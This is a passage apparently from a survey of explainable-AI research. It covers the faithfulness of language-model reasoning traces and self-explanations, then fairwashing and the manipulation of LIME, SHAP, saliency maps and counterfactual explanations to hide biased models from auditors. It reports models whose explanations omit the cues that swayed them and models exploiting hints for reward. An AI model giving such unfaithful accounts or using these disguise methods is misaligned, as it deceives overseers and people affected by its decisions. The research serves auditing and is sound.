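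The same approach gives very different results for newer models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the step-by-step reasoning of 16 models. On film reviews, removing a sentence changed the answer 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. They call reasoning with little effect "decorative", and in some cases it probably is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it for the task, but that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

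But removing one sentence is a weak test when later sentences repeat its result. For example, a trace might find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 by working out that the long side is 13, then adding 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. Deleting the first step leaves the 13 in the second, so the answer stays the same even if the model needed the first step to reach it. The test can therefore be misleading. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of Basu and Chakraborty's maths problems with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without it, but removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

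A model's reasoning trace sometimes contains an error that doesn't carry through to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the length of a triangle's long side as 16 and later uses 13 without comment. The model must have obtained the right value in some way that the trace doesn't show. Few researchers who rely on traces seem to check for such gaps. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, and it classified 217 as making central claims that depend on traces showing how the model reasons.

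### Comparing stated reasons with actual influences

Planting cues and cutting traces can show that something is wrong with an explanation without showing what it leaves out. A more informative test varies the facts already in a question. With Anna's loan application, a tester would change only her postcode, then only her income, and compare the effects on the model's answer with the reasons it gives.

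Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this into a general method. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

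In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. Each concept then gets two scores:

- its causal effect, which is how far changing it shifts the spread of answers (formally, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the change)
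- its stated effect, which is how often the explanations treat it as a reason

Faithfulness is the correlation between how much each concept influences the model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept. It is near 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and it can fall below zero if they mostly cite concepts that do not.

On questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each task had only 30 questions, and the uncertainty is large. GPT-4o's 90% interval on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The scores are therefore weak evidence for ranking the models, which are now old.

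In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. Another question described a rich man and a poor man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth and left the question just as ambiguous, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Its explanations had left out what was probably an effect of safety training, which makes models more cautious with questions about social groups.

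A single score can hide differences like these. GPT-3.5 scored best on the bias questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from tests of whether they help predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the cases in each of those pairs differed in at most two features.

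Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible points, or 33%. Explanations from every model helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

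Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations produced a larger gain for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit did not require self-knowledge.

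Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

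An explanation can predict decisions well without being faithful. The surrogate rule about a bank branch predicted all of the toy lender's decisions but gave the wrong reason for them. An explanation that cites something correlated with the real cause could have a high gain as long as the two occur together.

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure partly because they expect hint tests to stop working. As models become harder to sway with planted cues, there are fewer switched answers to examine, and a model could appear to improve only because the test no longer detects the problem. The open-weight models in Young's experiment still followed the cues in 20% to 45% of runs on average.

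### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that current faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations altogether. They make three objections.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so the cue may not have caused a switched answer, in which case the explanation is right to omit it. Repeating each question largely solves this problem, which is why Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers per question. Mayne and colleagues instead estimated how much randomness affected their results. For Qwen3-32B, random variation capped the possible gain at 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

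Trivial edits can also change an answer, such as removing a comma, an example given by Herrewijnen and colleagues. If adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, a tester who adds one about a professor cannot be sure that the mention of the professor changed it. Testers can control for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length and measuring how often the answer changes anyway. Young counted only switches to the suggested option, which helps but does not replace such a control.

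The remaining objection is to tests that delete words. A model may still label a review as negative after a tester removes every negative word, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Deleting or rewriting words can also make the text so strange that the model refuses to answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer may be evidence against an explanation that attributed the answer to the deleted words.

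These objections are good reasons to distrust a score from a single run of a single test, but they do not explain a result like the nursing example, where 100 trials on each side showed a large preference that the explanations never mentioned.

### Training for faithful explanations

Asking a model for better explanations seems to achieve little. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose from 14.1% to 15.4%.

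Training can also make a model's explanations more faithful, but nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful for it to copy. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate ones. They blanked out each word of a text in turn, found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. An explanation passed if blanking out the named word changed the model's answer. On short messages, the smaller of their two models passed 12% of the time before training and 30% after. Training a model to name important words also made it better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own answer, so it had learned more than the format of the training explanations.

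The 30% score is close to that of the explanations constructed for training, which themselves passed only 34% of the time. Many answers do not depend on any single word, so no one-word explanation could pass the test for them.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. They inserted a word into a question, for instance changing "Jordan stayed late" to "Jordan secretly stayed late", and checked whether the answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. This avoids the flaw in the hint test, because the model can no longer do well by mentioning everything.

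In two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 and 0.40. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly to new kinds of cue. After training on inserted words, one model reached a correlation of 0.18 on cues about what a user or teacher believed, and the other showed no transfer. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the answer, and they did not update this record, so part of the gain may come from the models' answers shifting towards it.

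Models given ordinary training on labelled examples learned to predict whether a word had changed their answer, but when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the word had no effect. A model's explanations may therefore leave out information that it can use for another task.

Training for other goals can make traces less faithful. Young reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, rewarding correct answers made traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 experiment in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. But in their own results, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both trained by reinforcement learning, depended most on individual steps, which suggests the opposite effect.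 However, they compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of that training.

### Summaries of traces

All the rates above for traces come from the full text, but many users see only a summary, which can leave out more. If 70% of traces mentioned a decisive cue and the summaries kept 80% of those mentions, readers would learn of the cue in 56% of cases. Even a summary that is accurate about the trace could mislead, because it lacks whatever the trace omitted. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether the trace or the summary left something out.

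The closest available evidence concerns final answers, not summaries. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue and searched the reasoning trace and the answer for words related to that cue. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared in the trace but not in the answer a user would read. Another 32.4% had them in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer.

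Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me*, interprets the gap as systematic suppression, which goes further than the data support. The prompts asked the models to select one option, and a short reply leaves out almost everything. GPT-OSS-120B had the starkest result, with cue words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, but in Basu and Chakraborty's tests the same model answered 62% of medical questions with a single token. The search terms also included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words than in a brief answer. Even so, anyone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence that a cue had influenced the model. Providers' summaries are longer than a one-letter answer and may keep more of that evidence, but checking this requires the full trace.

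## Fairwashing, or presenting an unfair model through fair-looking rules

The usual definition of fairwashing, from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), is promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they may not be. A lender can do this by publishing a short list of rules that agrees with its model on most applicants but treats different groups more equally than the model does.

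They imagined a company whose customers suspect discrimination and demand to know how it made its decisions. The customers or their auditor see the published rules but not the model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explains why a company might be tempted to fairwash. Making a model fairer often makes it perform worse for the advantaged group, and regulators and the public can reward a company only for what they see, so appearing fair is enough.

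### Ten changed decisions

Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for a loan. The model approves 30 from A and 15 from B. The lender then publishes rules that would have approved 25 from A and 20 from B.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 points | |
| The published rules | 25 of 50 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 points | 90% |

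The rules need to differ from the model on only ten people, refusing five members of A whom the model approved and approving five members of B whom the model refused. Nobody's actual loan decision changes. The lender can truthfully report a fidelity of 90%, even though the rules show only a third of the gap between the groups.

The five people in A have their loans, so they have little reason to complain. The five in B could notice that they meet the published rules, but they are only five of the 35 people in B whom the model refused, and each may assume that the lender made a mistake only in their case.

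Each changed decision moves the gap by two points here, so 15 changes would hide it, at a fidelity of 85%. It takes fewer changes when the disadvantaged group is small. If the model approves 54 of 90 people in A and 3 of 10 in B, the rates are again 60% and 30%. Rules that approve three more people in B show no gap, and their fidelity is 97% overall but only 70% in B. Overall fidelity is therefore least informative about small minorities. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes, however, that an auditor who can calculate fidelity for each group separately may spot the difference.

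### How LaundryML searches for rules

To show that fair-looking rules are easy to find, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a search program called LaundryML. It looks for rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case, with a default at the end. It gives each list a score, and lower is better:

score = (1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

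Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule, which keeps the list short. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to looking fair relative to describing the model accurately.

For example, an honest list of the same length as the published rules might disagree with the lender's model on 4 of the 100 applicants and show the full gap of 30 points. The lower score wins, so with β at 0.1 the honest list (0.066) beats the published rules (0.10). Raising β to 0.5 increases the honest list's score to 0.17 but leaves the published rules at 0.10, so the published rules win. LaundryML also returns many lists (50 for each setting in the experiments), and a dishonest company could choose whichever suited it.

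Aïvodji and colleagues ran the search on two public datasets. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive feature. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years, with race as the sensitive feature. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and applied it to a set of people representing the complaining customers. They then discarded every list that was more than half as unfair as the model and chose the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

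| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the chosen rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income rules hide the model's unfairness well, but the recidivism rules do so poorly. They contradict the model in a quarter of cases, so a group of defendants who compared their cases would soon find mismatches. Both rule lists still appeared fairer than the models when analysed with FairML, a tool that ranks inputs by their influence. Gender was the second most influential input in the income model but the least influential in its rules, and race fell from fifth place in the recidivism model to thirteenth in its rules.

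Fairwashing is easier when a company has to answer only one person. Its rules must match the model's output for that person and look fair among similar people, but they can be wrong about everyone else. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. With β at 0.9, they found each woman a rule list with no measurable unfairness, and each defendant a list at most half as unfair as the model. Since the company can write a new list for each complaint, two people may receive contradictory rules and would have to compare them to find out.

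Counterfactual explanations make fairwashing even easier. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE, a program that generates them, lets its user list the features an explanation may include. If a lender leaves demographic features off that list, no applicant will learn from an explanation that they would have got the loan if they belonged to another group.

### Why so many rules fit

If a set of rules disagrees with the model on ten out of 100 applicants, those ten could be any of more than 17 trillion combinations. Short rules can produce only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but that can still leave many to choose from. In the loan example, the visible gap could be anything from 10 to 50 points, depending on which ten applicants the rules and the model disagree on, while fidelity stays at 90%.

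Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. In symbols, it contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ (1 + τ) · L(f*)

where L measures error (here, disagreement with the model being explained), f* is a reference such as the best surrogate available, and τ is a tolerance. If the best rule list disagrees with the model on 8% of cases and τ is 0.25, the set contains every list that disagrees on 10% or fewer.

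In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) attribute fairwashing to the variety within this set of surrogates. If some show a much smaller gap than the model does, a dishonest company can publish one of those and report its fidelity honestly. The researchers proposed measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among surrogates of a given fidelity. They calculated this range for neural networks trained on two datasets, at fidelities from 70% to 98%. It was wider for Adult Income than for COMPAS, a version of the Florida records, which matched their finding that the income models were easier to fairwash.

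An honest analyst draws from the same set and may publish a fair-looking list by accident. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations rather than an exotic attack. They seem right about where the risk comes from, but the comparison between the two datasets suggests that its size varies a good deal.

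### New applicants and updated models

The rules in the 2019 experiments fitted slightly worse on people outside the complaining group, so an auditor might be able to expose fairwashed rules by testing them on new cases, or by waiting until the company updated its model. The 2021 experiments tested both methods. They added data on a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and on credit card defaults in Taiwan, and covered four types of model, three types of surrogate and four measures of unfairness.

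Fairwashing worked throughout. Logistic regression surrogates, which add up weighted inputs, could show less than half of a model's unfairness and still have a fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on the marketing data, 90% on the credit data and 81% on COMPAS. The credit models had little unfairness to hide, with gaps of only one to four points. Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, where the models had gaps of 14 to 31 points.

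The rules usually had about the same fidelity and apparent unfairness on new people as on the people they had been written for, and only a fraction of cases showed a considerable drop. Aïvodji and colleagues explain that fairwashing amounts to training a fair classifier to copy the unfair model's decisions. Any technique that helps fair classifiers stay fair on new data will also help fairwashed rules pass an auditor's test on a fresh sample. A company could therefore write its rules once and keep using them to justify later decisions.

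The evidence on updated models is weaker. The researchers wrote rules for one type of model and checked them against the other three. In the example they highlight, rules written for a neural network on the income data agreed with it 95% of the time and with the other models 93% to 95% of the time. Unfairness in that example was the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income for someone who didn't have one. The neural network's gap was about six percentage points and the rules were allowed a gap of five, so there was very little unfairness to conceal. The four models also had nearly the same accuracy and had learned from the same data, so they probably made mostly the same decisions. In some other combinations, the rules did not transfer at all. Fairwashed rules may well still match a model after a routine update, but these results are weak evidence about what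 happens when a company replaces its model with a very different one.

### Leaving race out of the rules

LaundryML makes the gap between groups look smaller. Rules can also leave the gap as it is and hide which features produce it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, assume that people judge a model mainly by the features they see in its explanation, and that they want to see some features, consider others prohibited, and don't care about the rest. They define an explanation as misleading if it leads someone to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one.

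Their simplest proof works like the toy lender's bank-branch rule. It uses two inputs, one wanted and one prohibited, that always have the same value. The model outputs 1 whenever the prohibited input is zero or more. The explanation is the same rule applied to the wanted input, so its fidelity is 100%.

Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so a more general theorem allows for error. It guarantees an acceptable-looking explanation whose disagreement with the model is at most

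a + 2r + s

Here a is the disagreement between the real model and the best simple explanation that may use any feature. r is the disagreement between the real model and the best substitute model that avoids the prohibited features, and s is the extra error from describing that substitute in simple, acceptable rules. If a is 2%, r is 3% and s is 1%, there must be a misleading explanation with a fidelity of at least 91%. The crucial quantity is r, which is small when the permitted features together predict the prohibited one, as a postcode often predicts race.

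Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail, with 37 features for each. Their domain experts were 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 some familiarity. The students first marked which features a model should use, and which it should leave out, when predicting whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

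The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It had one set of rules for African American defendants and another for everyone else. Under the first set, a man who did not pay rent counted as risky. The model's accuracy was 83%. Because it was itself a list of readable rules, the researchers could show it to some of the students to see how many would trust it knowing how it worked.

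The main experiment tested whether 41 of the students would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random, and read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

| What the group saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
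| An explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the wanted features | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading explanation raised the share of students who would trust the model nearly tenfold, from roughly one in eleven to eight in nine. The groups had only about ten students each, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The step from 70% to 88% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment shows the effect of leaving out race and gender but not of adding the features the students wanted. The students' written reasons support this interpretation, since they mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

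The students had told the researchers beforehand what they objected to. This let the researchers tailor the explanations to them, and it may also have primed the students to look for race and gender. A real company could run the same survey, but judges making real decisions might not react as the law students did to a hypothetical one.

The explanation that 88% of the students accepted still reproduced 98.2% of the model's decisions, so it must also have reproduced most of any racial gap in them. Applying its rules to a sample of defendants and counting the results by race could have revealed that gap, but the students saw only the rules. LaundryML's rules would show a smaller gap in such a count, but they match fewer of the model's decisions.

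The six students left over from the main experiment used an interactive version that let them ask for explanations broken down by features such as race. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the approach relies on the company to provide a tool that gives accurate explanations.

### Whether companies have done it

In all these experiments, researchers built both the unfair model and its disguise. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a company deliberately using fair-looking rules to hide an unfair model. Research on related forms of deception also lacks confirmed cases. For example, *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses simulated and public datasets to examine how a company could doctor the data it gives an auditor. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that companies don't fairwash, because outsiders usually see the explanation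 without the model and wouldn't notice successful fairwashing.

Some documented explanations could have hidden discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, bought Facebook advertisements aimed at volunteers and compared their targeting choices with the reasons Facebook gave. Each explanation showed at most one of the targeted attributes, and Facebook appeared to favour the most common. An advertiser who combined a sensitive attribute with a more common, harmless one could therefore expect users to see only the harmless one. The researchers did not show that advertisers had exploited this loophole. Facebook's explanations were still incomplete years later. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, found that most explanations for plainly local advertisements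 did not mention local targeting. They suspected that the company had moved to AI-driven targeting faster than it had updated its tools for explaining it.

Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model can make little difference to its results. Facebook built a tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers without using demographic features such as gender. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) found that the resulting audiences were skewed by gender almost as much as those from the ordinary tool, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Saying that the tool did not use gender would have been true, but it would have misled people about the results.

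The closest case in lending involves Earnest, a US student loan company that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle allegations by Massachusetts. According to the settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, one of Earnest's models had scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Employees who refused an application had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked educational factors that the models used, such as school rank and degree type, and when the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Sometimes they had to give a reason without knowing why the model had refused the applicant.

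An applicant whose college had counted against them could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason, much as Anna did. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The state alleged that the company knew or should have known that its practices were unfair or deceptive, but it did not allege that Earnest had left factors off the menu to make its models look fair. Earnest would have sent the same letters if nobody had kept the menu up to date.

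## How feature attributions are manipulated

An auditor who distrusts a company's published rules can ask to query the model and run LIME or SHAP on it herself, but the company can still build a model that gets innocuous scores from these methods. Someone who can alter a case before the software explains it can also change the scores. If the company runs the software itself, it can pick the method and settings that give the most convenient scores.

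### Disguising a model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies describe people who could not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that ordinary software can learn to tell such copies from real cases, so a model can treat the two differently. Suppose Anna's lender uses a model that decides real applications by postcode and artificial-looking ones by loan length. Most of LIME's altered copies look artificial, so LIME will give loan length as the reason for Anna's refusal, although the model refused her because of her postcode.

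The researchers tested this on three models built to use only race or gender. One predicted reoffending among the 6,172 Florida defendants in the COMPAS data, one predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities, and one predicted credit risk for 1,000 German loan applicants. The disguised versions switched to an innocuous feature whenever a query looked artificial. The table shows the share of new cases in which the top attribution moved away from race or gender, and how often the versions built to fool SHAP still made the same decisions as the biased model.

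| Data | Real basis of the decision | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased models in every case. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes made different decisions, because the innocuous feature decided the outcome whenever the software misclassified a real community as an artificial one. If that feature agreed with the biased model half the time by chance, a mismatch of 25% means that it decided the outcome for about half of the communities, and SHAP's explanations were correct to leave race out for those.

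The disguise has other limits. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a company would need to know which method the auditor would use. When Slack and colleagues used two innocuous features instead of one, the disguise removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. The disguise also hides race only in the attributions, so an auditor could still see that decisions differ by race by comparing outcomes.

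More recently, researchers have looked for methods that are harder to fool. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a new explanation method as invulnerable to this kind of disguise and tests it on the same three datasets. But the models in that test were designed to mislead LIME and SHAP, and a company that expected the new method could try to design a model to mislead it.

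### Retraining a model to hide a feature

A company can also hide a model's use of a feature without detecting anybody's queries. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) gave trained neural networks further training with a penalty for being sensitive to one chosen feature, such as gender. Many attribution methods depend on how the output responds to small changes in a feature. A model can barely respond to small changes around "male" or around "female" and still treat men and women differently, because its output can change between those two values.

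The retraining worked against six attribution methods at once, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. In the Adult Income data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before retraining and for almost nobody afterward. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 people to 29. Accuracy on new cases dropped by only two to three percentage points on three datasets, and by four to six on the German credit dataset.

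The retrained models differed from the originals more than the small loss of accuracy suggests. Between 7% and 19% of their predictions on new cases changed. For example, if 20 out of 200 predictions change, 13 from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only three percentage points. The models' unfairness also changed, in no consistent direction, and some became fairer. Dimanov and colleagues found evidence that the models still used the hidden features, because they were more accurate than models trained with the feature held constant. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still use a feature that has a low attribution score, but not that every retrained model was as biased as before.

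Even an accurate score of zero would not prove that a model is fair. In an example the same researchers constructed, a model that ignores age accepts both of the older people who deserve a good outcome but rejects the only young person who does.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers to produce misleading saliency maps. They imagined a developer who discovers that a model is biased and, instead of fixing it, retrains it so that a regulator's saliency maps look harmless. Some of their retrained networks produced maps that highlighted the border of the image, whatever it showed. Others were meant to swap the maps for two objects, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same image.

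The accuracy of the networks' top predictions fell by about two percentage points. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, method and type of manipulation, the uninformative maps met the researchers' threshold for success on more than half of 10,000 images. Swapping objects was less reliable, working on most images for some combinations but almost never on one of the three networks.

Retraining might have changed what the networks relied on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on one retrained network by removing pixels from images and measuring the effect on its output. Removing the pixels that the original map ranked highest affected the original and retrained networks almost equally. Removing the pixels that the new map ranked highest had less effect than removing pixels at random. The retrained network therefore still relied on roughly the same parts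 of the image, and the new map was inaccurate.

Grad-CAM produced that map even though it had passed the sanity checks, so a method can pass them and still produce misleading maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. Altering the network to produce a convincing false map lowered its accuracy by about ten points, even when an answer counted as correct if it was among the network's five top-ranked answers.

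### Why models leave room for false attributions

Training settles how a model behaves on realistic cases but leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely open. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose formula gives gender nine times the weight of income. The bank adds each applicant's taxes as a further input. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so the expression

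0.4 × income − taxes

is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a single decision. But a gradient attribution asks what would happen if income changed while taxes stayed the same, or the reverse. If the multiple is large, both inputs appear enormously important and gender looks negligible.

Anders and colleagues proved more generally that for any classifier, another exists that gives the same output on all realistic data and has a gradient map close to whatever map the manipulator wants. If realistic data vary in d independent directions and the input has D numbers, the average squared error of the false map is at most d/D, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. For 50 directions and 1,000 numbers, this limit is 0.05. The match can be this close because most directions lead away from realistic data, and training does not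 constrain the gradient in those directions.

The proof covers gradients and two related methods, and it depends on d being much smaller than D. Popoola and Sheppard overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues propose modified attributions that ignore the unrealistic directions and are much harder to manipulate.

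### Changing the image and keeping the prediction

Someone who cannot alter a model may still be able to manipulate its feature attributions by altering its inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made barely visible changes to 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the saliency maps shifted. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a lorry to a cloud above it.

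Some of this instability occurs without an attacker. When random noise as strong as the designed changes was added, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. However, the noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, whereas the designed changes moved the highlighted area somewhere else.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce false attribution maps that they had chosen in advance. The map for one altered photograph of a dog matched that of a cat photograph. Another image's map spelled out a statement that it had been manipulated. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each, and the classification never changed.

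A hillside shows how this is possible. A walker who follows a contour line stays at the same height, but the direction of steepest ascent can swing from north to east along the way. The network's score for its chosen label corresponds to the height, and a gradient map records the direction of steepest ascent. For a small change δ to an image x, the map changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

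Here S is the score, ∇S is its gradient, and H measures how sharply the surface curves. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient map cannot change. Deep networks curve sharply, and an image contains many thousands of numbers, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the map. Averaging over a wider area makes the map harder to manipulate, and Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack. Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed out the sharp bends in the network before calculating the maps, and could largely recover the originals.

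Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the altered map correctly shows which pixels the network is most sensitive to at the altered image, so the attribution method hasn't made a mistake. The problem is that this sensitivity changes abruptly. A doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy assumes that scans that look the same will have the same map, and this assumption can fail even when each map is accurate.

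To design such a change, the attacker needs the network's gradients, and therefore a copy of the network or a good substitute. The attacker must also be able to alter the image before the software explains it. The method suits images better than forms because, as Goethals and colleagues note, people may notice altered entries in a table more easily than slightly altered pixels. Any change to Anna's income of £30,000, for example, would be visible.

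### Steering the search for a counterfactual

Many programs look for a counterfactual by starting from the applicant's details and changing them in small steps towards approval. They may stop at a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes how a company could exploit this by training its model so that a slightly different starting point leads to a much easier route to approval.

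For example, an auditor might find that the software tells refused applicants in both groups to earn about £15,000 more. The lender could then slightly adjust the files of the group it prefers, and the same software would tell those applicants to earn only £2,000 more. The audit would have been accurate for the unadjusted files. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that this works against four common search methods. It covers only neural networks and leaves open whether decision trees and rule lists, which lenders and courts often use, have the same weakness. Unlike the attacks on images, this one requires control of both the model and the applications.

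### Choosing a convenient explanation

A provider may be able to obtain a preferred explanation without altering the model or the input. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to do this, all of which produce technically correct explanations: switching to another explanation method, changing the settings, or, where the software involves chance, rerunning it until a suitable result comes up.

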